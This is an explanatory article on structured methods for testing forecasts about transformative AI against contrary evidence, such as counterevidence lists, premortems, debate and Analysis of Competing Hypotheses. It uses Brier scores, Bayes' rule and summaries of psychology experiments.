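# Structured disconfirmation practices in forecasts about transformative AI

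## What it means to test a forecast against contrary evidence

Structured disconfirmation practices are set procedures that make forecasters look for, record or test evidence against their own forecasts. Intelligence agencies teach several of them to analysts, and researchers have tried others in forecasting tournaments. People who forecast when very powerful AI will arrive, and what it will do, have also adopted them, though it is far from obvious that this improves their forecasts.

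On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its largest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this the group derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's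 model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

A forecast can be accompanied by a list of counterevidence, meaning evidence that is more likely to turn up if the forecast is wrong than if it is right. Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, wrote such a list in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He argues that Anthropic may have given its researchers far more computing power for experiments, and that in one model of AI progress, doubling that supply relative to trend speeds up progress 1.24-fold with no extra help from AI. He also distrusts the staff polls in which Anthropic's researchers reported working up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers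 what they would trade for frontier AI, their answers implied a gain of about 1.3-fold. Naam (2026) adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of task AI can handle at 33 times what OpenAI observes in its internal work, and 41 times what Google observes. Forecasters can also write such lists about their own work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their older method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knew what length of coding task would amount to full automation of coding.

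A list like this doesn't show which entry matters most, hence the interest in cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a forecaster's view on the larger question. For Tadepalli, the "most cruxy" link is the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts at everything, because a shortage of data from other fields might delay that step, and METR's evidence has no bearing on it. Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*, taking the report as a strong reason to expect automated AI research sooner but only a moderate reason to expect runaway progress afterwards.

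Finally, an opponent can agree to a test in advance. After an argument on social media that began in March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, and by August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind compared forecasts of superintelligence in a conversation that Patel (2026) hosted and summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it around 20%. To make that a test, they would still have to agree on a judge and a measure.

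### What such forecasts are about

Transformative AI is the broadest milestone in this field. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His examples included systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs, and systems whose contributions to science dramatically speed up some other transformative technology. Because the definition is based on effects on the world, a superhuman AI researcher is a step towards transformative AI, and whether it transforms anything depends on what follows. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the term misunderstood it.

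A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. A forecaster might give 10% to a date before 2028, 50% to a date before 2032 and 80% to a date before 2050, with the remainder for later or never. People often quote only the median date, which hides how wide the distribution is. They also use different milestones, so two people with "2030 timelines" may be forecasting very different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, found six milestones in use: an AI with particular capabilities, some impact in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, AI running AI research without people, visible takeover, and everybody's death.

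### Scoring a forecast

To ask whether a practice makes forecasts better, one needs a measure of "better". The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

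The score combines two skills. The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. The second is telling events from non-events by giving high probabilities to what will happen and low probabilities to what won't. For example, suppose three hypothetical forecasters each answer ten questions, and five of the ten events happen.

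| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Tells events from non-events? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on all ten | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| B | 80% on five, of which four happen; 20% on five, of which one happens | Yes | Fairly well | 0.16 |
| C | 60% on the five that happen; 40% on the five that do not | No, far too timid | Perfectly | 0.16 |

A is perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone. B and C tie, for different reasons, and would need different advice. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to pull the parts apart:

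$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{separation} + \text{base uncertainty}$$

When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency of events in that group. Separation is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Base uncertainty depends only on the questions, and is 0.25 when half the events happen. The sum is $0 - 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16$ for B and $0.16 - 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.16$ for C. A practice that only taught people to be less confident might reduce calibration error without improving separation.

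### Why look for contrary evidence at all

The case for these practices starts from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "numbers going up by two", proposed triples such as 8, 10, 12, heard that these fitted, and grew confident. The actual rule was any three numbers in ascending order. They could have discovered their mistake only by proposing a triple that fitted this rule but not their guess, such as 1, 2, 10.

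AI forecasters seldom get so clear an answer, which leaves more room for the bias. In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse compared the arguments for short and long timelines, and some of the same facts appear on both sides. AI's rapid gains on benchmarks suggest that little is left to do, but they would also be expected if benchmarks measured only the abilities that are easy to measure. A person on either side can therefore fit the next high score into their existing view. Tadepalli called the reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". Mowshowitz, who is much closer to the AI Futures Project's view, complained that people who were now revising their timelines should have done so months earlier, and asked what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to contain. His question is useful because evidence that a forecaster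 already expected should not move the forecast much.

Making forecasters search for evidence against their own view may not correct their bias, though it seems a natural remedy. They can choose weak objections and dismiss them quickly.

### Three things a practice can do to a forecast

Testing a forecast against contrary evidence can make it more accurate. To show this, an experimenter would randomly assign forecasters to use the practice or not, give both groups the same questions, and compare their Brier scores once the answers are known. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to list objections to their own views may already be better forecasters. A changed forecast after the exercise is weaker evidence, since the new number may be further from the truth than the old one.

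A practice can also clarify a disagreement without changing the accuracy of either forecast. Three tests of this are whether each opponent can state the other's reasons in a form the other accepts, whether both name the same question as the one that divides them, and whether their forecasts move by roughly as much as they said they would once that question is answered. The third test is the hardest to pass and probably the most telling. The conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil did well on the second, since Erdil traced most of the gap to whether AI could keep improving itself very rapidly on a fixed stock of computing power, which he thought 10–20% likely within three years. This clarified the disagreement but didn't settle whether 20% or 50% is more accurate.

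The remaining possibility is that the forecast only looks more careful. A forecaster might list five objections, answer each in a sentence and leave the probability unchanged, yet readers trust the forecast more. An experiment could test this by showing readers the same forecast with and without the list. If the list raises trust, but forecasters who write lists score no better than those who don't, the practice reassures readers without improving forecasts. For a single published forecast, one can only check roughly whether any objection changed the probability, and whether any would change it if it turned out to be true. An unchanged probability proves little by itself, because the forecaster may have weighed the objections before settling on it.

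### Why AI forecasts are hard to check

Testing a forecast depends on knowing the outcome, and with AI the outcome often doesn't arrive, or doesn't arrive in time. Erdil gives even odds of full automation by 2040, which is too late to help anyone judge a procedure used in 2026, so people grade earlier predictions instead. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with the first year of events and found that quantitative measures had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A different way of averaging the same predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These grades cover only the lead-up to the events that the scenario's central claims describe.

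The big milestones are also one-off events. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability is exactly 50% and Erdil's is exactly 20%. If the AI they discussed arrives before 2029, Kokotajlo scores 0.25 and Erdil 0.64. If it does not, Kokotajlo again scores 0.25 and Erdil 0.04. So even if 50% were the right number, Erdil would get the better score half the time. A timeline that gives a probability for every year is still tested only once, because a single arrival date settles all its forecasts.

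People also disagree about what would count as contrary evidence. The 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, pointed out that this prediction comes with no definition of AGI. A panel of experts that defined it as AI that surpasses top-decile experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost, had a median date of 2050. It is hard to tell how much of the 23-year gap is disagreement about the world rather than about what AGI means. Benaich does grade his own predictions every year. He marked two of the previous ten as right, three as wrong and five as partly right, a grade that leaves some room for judgment.

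That leaves few settled questions. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 11 prominent predictions about AI. Five had been settled, and one of those had proved correct. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so we can infer little about forecasters in general from that ratio, but the count illustrates the difficulty fairly well. If forecaster B from the table answered only five independent questions of the same kind, the standard error of B's average score would be about 0.11, which is more than B's advantage over A. With a hundred questions, it would fall to 0.024.

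One way around the shortage is to trust forecasters with a good record on other questions. Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems built for forecasting now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary tournament questions, but adds that researchers still need to learn how that success declines on less ordinary ones. Specialists' success may not carry over to other subjects either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people who forecast AI's capabilities well did much worse on politics and culture, which will increasingly decide how AI turns out.

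Outsiders may not see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative for its conclusions, and METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A critic listing evidence against the 2027 claim has to do so without that material.

### The objection that one number hides ignorance

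Some risk analysts think the problem starts earlier, with asking for a probability at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die with three faces seen, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But the three unseen faces could also have stars, so the die could have anywhere from one to four. Lohn calls the lower bound of 1/6 Belief and the upper bound of 4/6 Plausibility, and the gap between them is ignorance. He argues that we are mostly ignorant about the chance of AI catastrophe, because there is no history of repeated events to draw on.

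He would have experts divide their confidence among certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, with the three parts adding up to one. The splits [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 0.25, because the first part is a quarter of the sum of the first two. A policymaker who hears only "25%" from both experts cannot distinguish the first, who has strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, from the second, who has almost no evidence and would call catastrophe almost entirely plausible, at 0.997.

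A probability can be scored once the question settles. A forecast of 0.25 earns a Brier score of 0.06 if the event doesn't happen and 0.56 if it does, and over enough questions those scores expose a poor forecaster. A Belief of 0.001 with a Plausibility of 0.997 is compatible with nearly anything, so no outcome could count against the person who stated it. The probability's advantage shrinks when only a handful of questions ever settle. Lohn's practical proposal lets forecasters keep the probability. He wants people to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The second question is a request for counterevidence, and a forecaster can answer it in writing on the day the forecast comes out.

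## Writing down the reasons a forecast could be wrong

A forecaster working alone can test a forecast by listing reasons it might be wrong, arguing for the opposite view, imagining that it has failed and explaining why, or making a second forecast from different assumptions and averaging the two. Psychologists have run experiments on all of these methods, mostly with students and often with trivia questions. Many of the experiments measured people's confidence, and fewer measured their accuracy.

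### How far a contrary reason should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here $H$ is the event and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the event is coming with how probable it is if the event isn't.

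Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, then learns that the newest models have barely improved at month-long projects. She thinks the chance of seeing this was 30% if automation is coming by 2030 and 60% if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5. Her odds were 40 to 60, or 2/3. Halving them gives 1/3, or a probability of 25%. A ratio of 0.8 would have lowered her forecast only to 35%, and a ratio of 0.1 would have lowered it to 6%.

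She also writes down that language models still make things up. If she expected that equally in both cases, the ratio is 1 and her forecast shouldn't change, no matter how high she lists the item or how much she writes about it. Items like this are tempting to include because they are true and sound critical.

The same arithmetic reveals subtler mistakes. If stalled models would lower her forecast from 40% to 25%, then models that don't stall must raise it to about 54%, because she thought that outcome 70% likely if automation is coming and 40% likely if it isn't. Somebody who would lower a forecast on bad news but wouldn't raise it when the bad news doesn't come has made a mistake. She also can't multiply the ratios for different items unless the items are independent. Two independent items with a ratio of 0.5 each would take 40% to 14%, but if the second follows necessarily from the first,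 it adds nothing. Objections she had already weighed should change nothing either, so these exercises can improve a forecast only when they bring up evidence she had neglected or underweighted.

### Listing reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether people neglect such evidence. Volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions this way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

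| What people wrote | Correct answers | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One reason for their answer | 62.4% → 62.2% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One reason against it | 63.8% → 65.3% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

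Each cell gives the result for ordinary answers, then the result with written reasons. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers.

The full list also cut the Brier score from 0.246 to 0.209, so this is one of the few experiments to find a gain in accuracy. A little under half of the gain came from better calibration. The rest came from more correct answers and better separation of right answers from wrong ones, though neither change was statistically significant by itself. Practice might have contributed to the gain, because everyone answered the ordinary questions first, but the second experiment found no sign that people improved from one set of questions to the next.

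In the second experiment, calibration improved significantly only when people were asked for a single contrary reason and no supporting one. Balanced lists of pros and cons may therefore do little to improve forecasters' calibration. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people also wrote a supporting reason, their contrary reason often merely qualified it. People also found contrary reasons hard to produce, and 11 of the 66 asked for one wrote only or mostly supporting reasons.

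In the first experiment, people's confidence correlated at 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons they gave for their chosen answer, but at 0.00 with the total strength of the reasons against it. This is strange, because under Bayes' rule a strong objection should lower confidence more than a weak one. Writing objections seems to have made people less sure in general, but not more so when their objections were strong.

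In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried a broader instruction. In two experiments with 150 people, participants judged new evidence on social issues or tested their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told them to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. Both approaches reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The experiments measured bias, so they don't show whether people's conclusions became more accurate.

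Other experiments give modest support. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*, people trained to think in opposites were significantly more likely to solve Wason's number puzzle, which has a right answer, so the result is evidence about accuracy. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite reduced the effect of a high starting figure on people's ratings of a supplier, but only for some ratings. The average rating for cost fell from 6.21 to 5.75, about a third of the spread between people, while the rating for service didn't change significantly. A well-known median date for AGI could plausibly affect a forecaster in the same way as the high starting figure.

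It is uncertain how the technique works. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people who consider the opposite may just split the difference between two possibilities, or feel less certain and retreat to the middle. Koriat's volunteers did answer "50%" more often and "100%" less often. Moving toward 50% helps people who are overconfident but hurts people who are too timid. Forecaster C's Brier score in the earlier table, for example, would worsen from 0.16 to 0.25 with a forecast of 50%.

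### When a long list backfires

Listing many objections can work less well than listing a few, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). They gave 56 students an account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of the students learned who had won, listed either two or ten ways in which the other side might have won, and then estimated the probability of that alternative. The average estimate was 45% among those who had to list two and 24% among those who had to list ten.

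In a second experiment, 79 students estimated the probability of the outcome that had supposedly happened. Students who knew the outcome and listed nothing gave it 58%. Those who had to list ten alternatives gave it 68%, so the exercise made the outcome seem more inevitable. Those who listed two gave it 54%, which was not significantly different from the estimate of those who listed none. Students found it much harder to think of ten alternatives than two, and apparently concluded that there couldn't be many.

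*Debiasing the hindsight bias* repeated the effect with a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election, using lists of four and twelve. It also found that the effect disappeared when people blamed the difficulty of filling the list on their own lack of knowledge. This makes sense because an expert who searches hard and finds few objections has learned something about the forecast, while someone who knows little about chip supply will find few objections involving it, however many there are.

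The lesson for forecasters is tentative, because these were judgments about past events and nobody scored them for accuracy. Koriat's volunteers did well when they tried to list every reason, which seems to contradict this lesson, but they wrote only about three reasons per question, for and against both answers combined, and presumably stopped when thinking of more got hard. A forecaster is probably better off with two or three good objections than with a quota of ten.

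### Assuming that the forecast has failed

A premortem begins by assuming that a plan or forecast has failed. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the version that Gary Klein recommended to project teams in 2007. The leader tells the team that its plan has failed spectacularly, and each member privately writes down every possible cause. The members then take turns reading out their reasons, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. A forecaster working alone can write "It is 2030 and I was wrong" and explain what happened.

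The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its popularity suggests. Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The experimenters counted the reasons but did not judge their quality. Klein nevertheless made the much stronger claim that the ability to "correctly identify" reasons improved by 30%.

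According to Collins, Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed (a premortem) reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The experiment measured confidence in a plan, so it can't show whether the lower confidence or the restored confidence was more accurate.

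Gallop and Bischoff (2016) did assess the quality of the reasons. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. They were also better at spotting the risks that had surprised people in the real project. This is the best evidence that a premortem produces better reasons as well as more of them, though the participants worked in teams and did not have to state a probability.

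In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reported studies with 2,345 participants, some of whom were predicting basketball playoffs or fantasy football results. Premortems, in which people imagine failure in advance, lowered participants' confidence but made them no more likely to do more research or update their predictions. They also led participants to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. Someone forecasting AI might similarly think of a war or a new law before thinking of a misread benchmark.

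### Making a second estimate and averaging

Forecasters can also use the reasons against their first estimate to make a second one instead of correcting the first. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students at the University of Basel to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Fifty had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons suggested it was too early or too late, and estimate again. The other 51 estimated again without these instructions. The researchers then averaged each student's two answers.

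Averaging two estimates helps when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100 and the estimates are 110 and 80, the average is 95, which is off by 5. The average is closer to the truth than the first estimate as long as the second estimate errs in the other direction and its error is less than three times as large.

Students who reasoned from opposite assumptions reduced their error by 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for those who just repeated the task. The effect size was 0.53, so the average gain was about half the spread of gains between students. About a quarter of the students did worse. Averaging their estimate with another student's would have reduced the error more, by 7.1%.

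White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data and found no benefit from the special instruction. Students who just estimated again had given the same date 20% of the time, compared with under 1% for those told to assume they were wrong. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated each student's gain on every question and taken the median. Because so many answers were unchanged, that median was zero for 29 of the 51 students who just estimated again. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from an error of about 131 years, with effect sizes of 0.38 and 0.39.

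Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, that the advantage depends on the measure. They argued, reasonably, that people's reluctance to change their answers is a psychological fact and that a measure needn't exclude it. Averaging two of one's own estimates helps a little on either measure, but it is doubtful whether the contrary reasons add anything.

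The method also suits dates better than probabilities, because a yes-or-no event ends up as 1 or 0 and two probabilities can never fall on opposite sides of it. A forecaster who averages 40% and 20% to get 30% will improve on the average Brier score of the two forecasts by only 0.01, whatever happens. The closest this research came to AI timelines was a forecast of the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election, which Herzog and Hertwig mention briefly. People predicted the parties' results from their own perspective and then from that of somebody unlike them, and averaging the two predictions gave similar gains.

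### Asking a language model for the opposing case

Forecasters no longer have to think of objections themselves, because a language model can write them in seconds. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and Park (2024) tested a related kind of help on 991 people, who each answered six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant designed to give superforecaster-quality advice. Others had one designed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates, which are how often similar events happened in the past. A control group had a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice.

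Both assistants made people's predictions between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group's. Without one question that had an outsized influence, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the deliberately overconfident one. The researchers measured accuracy on actual forecasts, which is rare in this literature. But since even the overconfident assistant helped this much, the benefit may have come mostly from extra information or a second opinion rather than from hearing the other side.

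Prompting a model to question its own forecast has worked less well. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared more than thirty prompts. A premortem prompt changed the Brier score by −0.008, too little to distinguish from chance, and prompts for pros and cons, self-critique and simulated debate made no significant difference either. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.03. Bayes' rule is correct, but a forecaster who applies it to several bad guesses can end up further from the truth than one who answers directly. That may have happened to the models, and it could happen to a person too. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these results may not hold for current ones.

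Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, came closer to testing the counterarguments themselves. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the person could question both. In others, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had picked at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with the single adviser. Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing only one side, which is worse than the 0.25 people would have scored by answering 50% every time.

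The sessions most relevant to forecasters are those in which the single adviser argued against the person's first answer, as a devil's advocate would. People whose first answer was wrong ended up with the right one 75% of the time, but people whose first answer was right gave it up 51% of the time. Overall, accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Asking a chatbot only for the case against a forecast therefore seems risky, and asking for both sides seems safer. It is uncertain whether this applies to AI timelines, because the debaters could cite scientific papers that had already settled the claims they were arguing about.

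### A timeline update with evidence on both sides

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, is a useful published example because it weighs evidence in both directions and gives probabilities before and after the update. The probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 fell from about 25% to about 15%, and the probability by the start of 2033 fell from about 50% to 45%.

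Much of the evidence concerned METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Item | Direction | Stated strength |
|---|---|---|
| Models had not reached eight-hour tasks at 50% reliability, as very fast progress might have implied | Later | None |
| The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically | Sooner, at least for 2033 | A "reasonable case", but outweighed |
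| GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model | Later | "Some evidence" that returns were weak |
| Models were unlikely to manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028 | Later | A probability of about 25% |

None of these items has a likelihood ratio, and the 25% in the last row is itself a forecast. The totals, however, imply a combined ratio. For 2029, the odds fell from 1:3 to 3:17, a ratio of about 0.53. For 2033, the ratio was about 0.82. Some of this change comes from part of the period having passed without automation, rather than from evidence about benchmarks.

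The update lowered the probability of automation before 2029 from 25% to 15%, raised the probability of automation between 2029 and the start of 2033 from 25% to 30%, and raised the probability of a later date, or never, from 50% to 55%. These changes imply that the evidence is twice as likely if automation comes in the middle period as if it comes before 2029, but only about 9% more likely than if it comes later or never. The list was therefore an argument against very early dates, but it had almost no bearing on whether automation would come in the early 2030s or later.

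One can also work out how strong a single item of evidence would have to be to explain a change in a forecast. Suppose the missing leap to eight-hour tasks accounted for the whole change to the 2029 forecast, and a year without such a leap was 95% likely if automation was further off. Then such a year must have been about 50% likely even if automation was coming before 2029. Someone who thinks most fast paths would look unremarkable in 2025 could dispute the 50% figure more easily than a phrase like "some evidence".

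The forecast's probabilities are also in slight tension. Redwood Research gave AI about a 25% chance of being able to do month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and thought full automation was unlikely to follow within the remaining year. If "unlikely" means less than 50%, these cases account for less than 12.5 of the 15 percentage points. The rest would have to come from cases in which AI passed both milestones during 2028, although Redwood Research thought the gap between them would probably be well over a year. Rounding could explain the difference.

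Reaching month-long tasks by 2028 would have required the time horizon to double every 96 days, about twice as fast as the long-run trend. METR later estimated that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. That estimate covers one company's overall progress, so it is only loosely comparable, but it is evidence for the path Redwood gave a 25% chance and a reason to move the 2029 forecast back up.

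## Scoring rival hypotheses in a matrix

Someone who lists objections to one forecast can easily forget to check whether a rival forecast holds up any better against them. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to make analysts compare the rivals. They list the hypotheses side by side, score each one by the evidence inconsistent with it, and tentatively accept the one with the lowest score. British and American agencies teach ACH as a remedy for confirmation bias.

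### The eight steps

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested the method in this form:

1. List all the hypotheses. Only one of them can be true, and together they should cover every possibility.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working across each row, rate the item's consistency with each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
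4. Remove items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis whose total is closest to zero ranks first.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

Analysts work across the rows because Heuer thought they would otherwise concentrate on their favourite hypothesis. The fifth step is unusual because it ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them. A hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 therefore ranks below one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, although the evidence for the first looks much stronger. The idea probably comes from Karl Popper, who argued that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans can prove it. Mandel and colleagues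 object that intelligence questions are mostly about particular events, which a single piece of evidence can seldom rule out. Most questions about AI timelines are also of this kind.

Analysts often use software that also considers an item's credibility and relevance. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) copied one version for an experiment. In that version, a hypothesis loses four points for a "very inconsistent" rating if the item is high on both credibility and relevance, and one point if it is low on both.

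### How the count can go wrong

Suppose a forecaster is comparing two hypotheses about AI, which she treats as the only possibilities. H1 is that progress stays on trend to 2030, and H2 is that it stalls by 2028. She starts with 80% on H1 and 20% on H2. She then observes three events that she thinks are independent of one another under either hypothesis. She marks an event as inconsistent with a hypothesis if its probability under that hypothesis was below 50%.

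| Evidence | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 | Mark for H1 | Mark for H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company delays its next flagship model | 0.4 | 0.5 | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| AI companies raise their spending plans | 0.9 | 0.5 | Consistent | Consistent |
| New models handle longer software tasks | 0.9 | 0.5 | Consistent | Consistent |

H1 has one inconsistency and H2 has none, so ACH ranks the stall first. The fourth step makes this worse, because the last two items are consistent with both hypotheses and she would remove them. Bayes' rule gives a very different answer:

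$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.4}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 10.4$$

That makes the probability of H1 about 91%.

The count left out her starting probabilities and the two items that were each 1.8 times as likely if progress stays on trend. If she had started at 50–50, those items would still have put H1 ahead, at 72%. If she had kept her starting probabilities but ignored the items, H1 would have been at 76%. H2 leads only if she drops both the starting probabilities and the two items, and even then its probability is just 56%, because the delay was nearly as likely under H1. The mark "inconsistent" doesn't show how small that difference was. To outweigh everything else, the delay would have had to be about 13 times as likely under a stall as under H1.

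Counting only evidence against a hypothesis can be valid. If she filled each cell with the logarithm of the item's probability under that hypothesis, every entry would be zero or negative. With an extra row for the logarithms of her starting probabilities, the totals would be −1.35 for H1 and −3.69 for H2, and they would always rank the hypotheses as Bayes' rule does. H2 would lose 0.69 for each item it made only 50% likely and H1 would lose 0.11 for each item it made 90% likely, whereas ACH rounds both penalties to zero.

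Rough marks can also lead people who agree about the evidence to opposite conclusions. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items are mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A and three are more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. All three analysts score A at −5. The first saves −2 for extreme cases, so scores B at −3 and prefers B. The second uses −2 freely, so scores B at −6 and prefers A. The third scores B at −5 and has a tie.

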